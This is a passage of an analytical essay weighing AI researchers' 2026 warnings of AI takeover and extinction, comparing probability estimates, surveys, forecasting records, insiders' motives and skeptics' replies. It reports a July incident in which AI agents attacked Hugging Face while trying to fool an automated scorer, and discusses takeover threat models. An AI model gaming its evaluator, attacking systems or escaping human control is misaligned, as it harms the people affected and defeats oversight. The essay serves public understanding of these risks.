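The two sets of numbers are for different events. Hubinger's is for extinction, while Christiano's is for a loss of control that some or most people might survive. Christiano's figures also imply that he expects the danger to grow. If the first year carries a risk of 4 percent and all three years together carry 15 percent, the last two carry

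1 − 0.85 ÷ 0.96 = 11.5 percent

between them, or about 6 percent each.

### Did anyone else mention industry?

Selsam seems to have been the only one of these people to warn about industrialization in September. Pachocki wrote about hacking, blackmail and engineered pathogens, and Chughtai pointed to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Short posts saying that AI could kill everyone usually don't specify how, so the fact that the others didn't mention industrialization doesn't mean they disagree with Selsam.

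Christiano came closest to Selsam's warning when he said in November that many people might die shortly after an AI takeover "if we were unable to maintain a habitable environment". This fits his older view that the by-products of rapid industry could kill people. Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar point a few days before Selsam wrote, with a comparison to species that lost their habitat.

No one has published a probability for the outcome Selsam described, but multiplying two existing guesses gives a rough one. Christiano put the chance of losing control within three years at 15 percent. Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that industrial growth kills everyone after a takeover at 15 percent, and the chance that it kills a large share of people at 25 percent. Multiplying gives about a 2 percent chance that everyone dies this way and a 4 percent chance that a large share of people do. Greenblatt and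 Christiano may not mean the same thing by losing control, and the deaths could come years after it. The result mainly shows that someone can be very worried about AI and still think the outcome Selsam described is unlikely.

### Christiano's November lectures and a disputed 20 percent

In November Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. In the transcript *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he opened by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He declined to give a single figure, saying that someone might put the risk at 10, 50 or 90 percent and that no model or past record could settle it. He thought the odds of a takeover would be roughly even if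 developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hoped the real chance was much lower because they would not do that.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, changes some of this. The article opens with a coin toss over "the next year or so", but Christiano was discussing three years and tied the coin toss to the fastest possible development. Wilkins also describes AI accidents becoming the most likely cause of death within months. Christiano said an AI accident was the most likely reason most people in the room would die, at whatever age. That is less extreme than it sounds. Cancer is the leading cause of death in Canada but accounts for only about a quarter of deaths there, so an AI accident could be the most likely single cause for someone with a 70 percent chance of dying of something else.

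Wilkins also credits Christiano with estimating a "maybe 20 percent" chance that, within a year, AI misalignment will prevent people from living normally because they are dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage. Webtekno's *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* (2026), a Turkish report on the same lectures, attributes this estimate to Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research. Shlegeris is the more likely source, because Christiano had put the one-year risk of losing control at 4 percent in September and avoided giving an overall number in the lecture. The 20 percent also covers more than takeover, since Webtekno's examples of collateral damage include the release of biological weapons and major wars.

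Christiano sounded more alarmed in November than in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes the interviewer's summary that, without a slowdown, Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He was alarmed partly by AI's progress in mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI brought more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had, and his worry that research on AI itself could speed up similarly. But the November figures assume no slowdown, so they can't simply replace the September ones, which took everything into account.

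According to the introduction to the lectures' transcript, Christiano thinks the July attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but lacked two escalations: the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. This agrees well with the investigators' account, in which the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and seldom thought about people. It does not settle how likely those two escalations are, which is the hardest part of the forecast.

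### What broader surveys find

Nobody knows how many lab employees read the July letter and chose not to sign it. Survey organizers can at least count the people who don't answer, and they can invite people with no particular interest in catastrophe.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known survey of this kind, which the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. The group invited researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and about 15 percent, or 2,778 people, responded. It worded the question about catastrophe in three ways and put each version to a different random group.

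| Question, in short | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause that outcome? | 10% |
| Will future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years? | 5% |

The answers are inconsistent, because the median for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. The general risk includes loss of control, so it must be at least as high. Mentioning control probably brought a particular scenario to mind. A median of 5 percent therefore shows little more than that a typical respondent thought the risk was low but well above zero. Over two-thirds of respondents also thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

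The low response rate matters less for the finding that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a lower figure, 6 to 8 percent of all those invited would still hold that view. Serious concern therefore extended beyond a handful of people at two companies, though the survey can't show whether it was common.

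The lab researchers expect the danger much sooner. Spread evenly over time, a 5 percent risk in a century is about 0.05 percent a year, while Hubinger's 10 percent in a decade is about 1 percent a year, or 20 times as much. Christiano's 15 percent in three years is over 5 percent a year, or about 100 times as much. The survey's question also covers permanent disempowerment, so it is closer to Christiano's estimate, which is for loss of control, than to Hubinger's, which is for extinction. Most of the survey's respondents probably expected the risk to come late in the century, if at all, so the two groups would disagree much less about the risk from a particular powerful system.

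A forecasting tournament in 2022 produced even lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, debate the risks for months. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, which is stricter than the AI Impacts wording.

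The institute has since started a standing panel of more than 300 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, which it surveys repeatedly. In the first results, from late 2025, the experts gave an average chance of 23 percent to very rapid AI progress by 2030. They were forecasting AI's capabilities rather than its risks. All these results predate the attack on Hugging Face, and the views of most AI researchers outside the labs on extinction could now be quite different.

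### What the forecasting record adds

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on the difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of the year, but they reached 94 percent by September.

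This is a good reason to discount low risk estimates that depended on slow progress. It is tempting to go further and conclude that the people who were right about progress are right about catastrophe too, but a forecast of catastrophe has several parts:

P(extinction by a date) = P(superintelligence by then) × P(loss of control, given that) × P(extinction, given both)

Todd's results bear on the first part. Suppose someone had put the chance of superintelligence by 2035 at 20 percent, the chance of losing control of it at 10 percent, and the chance that everyone then dies at 25 percent. The product is 0.5 percent. If Todd's results persuade that person to triple the first figure to 60 percent, the product rises to 1.5 percent, which is still far below Hubinger's estimate. Revenue figures and mathematics scores cannot show whether the 10 percent estimate for losing control was right.

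Faster progress might affect the other parts indirectly, since it leaves less time for alignment work. But someone could also have been right about benchmarks because they understood how labs scale up training, which has little to do with what goals an unconstrained model would pursue. Company leaders had the most inside information of anyone Todd scored and were still slightly too optimistic, which is also a warning.

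### Money and marketing

Critics have long suspected AI companies of talking up the danger of their products to make them sound powerful. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, lists the usual charges of marketing, shifting blame and seeking regulation that would keep out competitors. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, takes the warnings seriously despite these charges. When Coxon resigned, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. Employees who hold equity stand to gain if investors believe that AI will soon be immensely capable.

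This explanation doesn't work for Coxon. He resigned two months before any of his OpenAI equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he gave up a stake that marketing would have made more valuable. Christiano wrote that he holds no OpenAI equity. Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI before joining a nonprofit. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, but he said in a 2022 talk, before Claude was on sale, that a model which thought it could kill people would probably do so.

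That explanation doesn't fit the others very well either. Hubinger wrote of aligning superintelligence that "we do not yet have a plan", which is an odd thing to tell investors, even if they may like to hear that a product is powerful. The warnings also helped the case for laws that would hurt the companies. Early in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence, and it would be strange for a company to seek such regulation to keep out rivals.

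Employment could also make insiders understate their fears. Coxon, quoted by Gizmodo, wrote that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear privately. Newport quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic as saying that more senior employees are generally more worried. Messages inside the company partly support both claims. After the resignation, one employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", according to The Irish Times, which suggests that colleagues had been saying the same things privately.

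Christiano's case shows how hard it is to find a researcher whose motives nobody questions. Wilkins asks why anyone who believed the danger was so great would sit on OpenAI's board. A former colleague in AI safety, commenting under Christiano's statement, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that ties to OpenAI have led safety researchers to behave with less integrity. The former colleague expects Christiano to stop talking frankly about the company. Others pressed him about a non-disparagement agreement. He confirmed that he had signed one when he left OpenAI in 2021 and had never discussed it publicly.

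Christiano says he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. His committee has the formal power to halt a model's release. If he thinks the labs will build these systems with or without him, taking the seat is consistent with being afraid. That belief is also convenient, and any worried researcher could use the same reasoning to justify keeping a well-paid job.

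The most sought-after researchers may risk little by speaking out. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that pay packages for elite researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars and that their scarcity gives them enormous leverage over their employers. OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some of these researchers had criticized. Less famous staff have more to lose, although signing the same letter as a thousand colleagues gives them some protection.

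### How many separate opinions are there?

A group of sincere people can share the same mistaken belief. Newton observes that Anthropic's sense of doom attracts talent to the company, and its founders left OpenAI because they thought it paid too little attention to safety. If someone was already worried when they joined such a company and works among worried colleagues, their announcement that insiders are worried adds little new information. Hubinger's 2022 talk is evidence against the marketing theory, but it also shows that he formed his opinion before the events of 2026.

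The September warnings were not independent of one another. Pachocki, Coxon, Hubinger, Steele, Kirsch, Engels and Chughtai had signed the July letter. Chughtai wrote "I too am extremely concerned" six days after Coxon's post and borrowed its phrase "earnestly believe".

The rule for updating odds after a safety test also applies to testimony. Suppose each of the seven would be one and a half times as likely to speak out if the danger were real. If they had reached their views separately, the odds would go up by a factor of 1.5^7, or about 17, which would raise a 5 percent estimate of catastrophe to 47 percent. If they all took their views from the same few colleagues and essays, they would count as a single witness, and the estimate would rise only to 7 percent. The factor of 1.5 is made up, but the gap between the two results shows how much depends on independence. The seven worked at three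 companies with different models, so they count as more than one witness, but probably far fewer than seven.

People who disagree also get less attention. An employee who thinks the danger is small has little reason to resign over it, and a post saying so would not get 159 million views. But Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation, told The New York Times that worried researchers had kept quiet for a very long time for fear of seeming alarmist (The Irish Times reprinted the report). Both effects are plausible, and only a survey of lab employees with a known response rate could show which is larger.

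### The skeptics' case

Much of the criticism of Coxon was about what he left out. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that he gave no documents, no examples of leaders ignoring a danger and no proposal for a law. She quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he revealed nothing private about their practices. This criticism is fair and limits what his post can prove. A reader who already knew about the July attack learned from the post that one more insider was frightened enough to leave. Forlini still thinks the post had value, partly because it made speaking out easier for others.

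In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport disputes the prediction itself. He argues that the frightening incidents all involved one narrow kind of system: an agent with hacking tools, weakened safeguards and few checks, left to run for days without supervision. He contrasts these with ordinary coding agents, citing an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of records of their work that found no high-severity incidents. He wants the companies to stop making the dangerous kind more powerful, and says they would lose almost nothing by doing so. He does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven, and he suspects that a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence motivates the companies.

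Newport describes the July agents accurately. The scan is reassuring about today's coding tools, but it is weak evidence about the far more capable systems that the warnings concern. His remedy may require giving up more than he thinks, since customers increasingly want agents that work for a long time without help, and Anthropic and OpenAI both want such agents for their own research. His doubts about capability also look weaker now, because he wrote on 9 September, before the October surge in mathematics. AI abilities are uneven, but Pachocki answers that an AI need only match people at enough things to be very dangerous.

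Gary Marcus, another critic of the AI companies, accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation but sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. According to the same article, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton calls a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable". The two men are partly addressing different questions. Marcus asks for a believable account of how everyone would die soon, which the September posts mostly don't supply, while Hinton's position requires only that nobody can be more than 90 percent sure extinction won't happen within a decade.

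### What insiders are in a position to know

Lab researchers are good sources on some questions. They see unreleased models, and they know how fast the models improved and how staff responded when something went wrong. Seniority helps, because a chief scientist sees results that most employees do not. When hundreds of lab researchers say that capabilities are growing faster than the ability to control them, outsiders should give that weight, particularly where the companies redact the evidence.

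The researchers have less authority on claims further removed from their lab work. Hubinger, Chughtai and Engels worked on alignment and can judge how well current methods work. Coxon and Selsam worked mainly on making models more capable, which tells them more about how soon powerful systems will arrive than about what goals those systems would have. None of them has observed an AI that people could not stop, so, like everyone else, they have to rely on arguments about how one would behave.

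Runaway industrialization is even further from AI researchers' expertise. Whether factories could double every year, and how much heat the planet could take before people died, are questions for economists, engineers and climate scientists. People don't learn how long it takes to open a copper mine by training language models. Selsam called industrialization only a good guess, and many more signatures from AI researchers would add very little on that part of his warning to Binder's growth tables and the waste-heat calculation.
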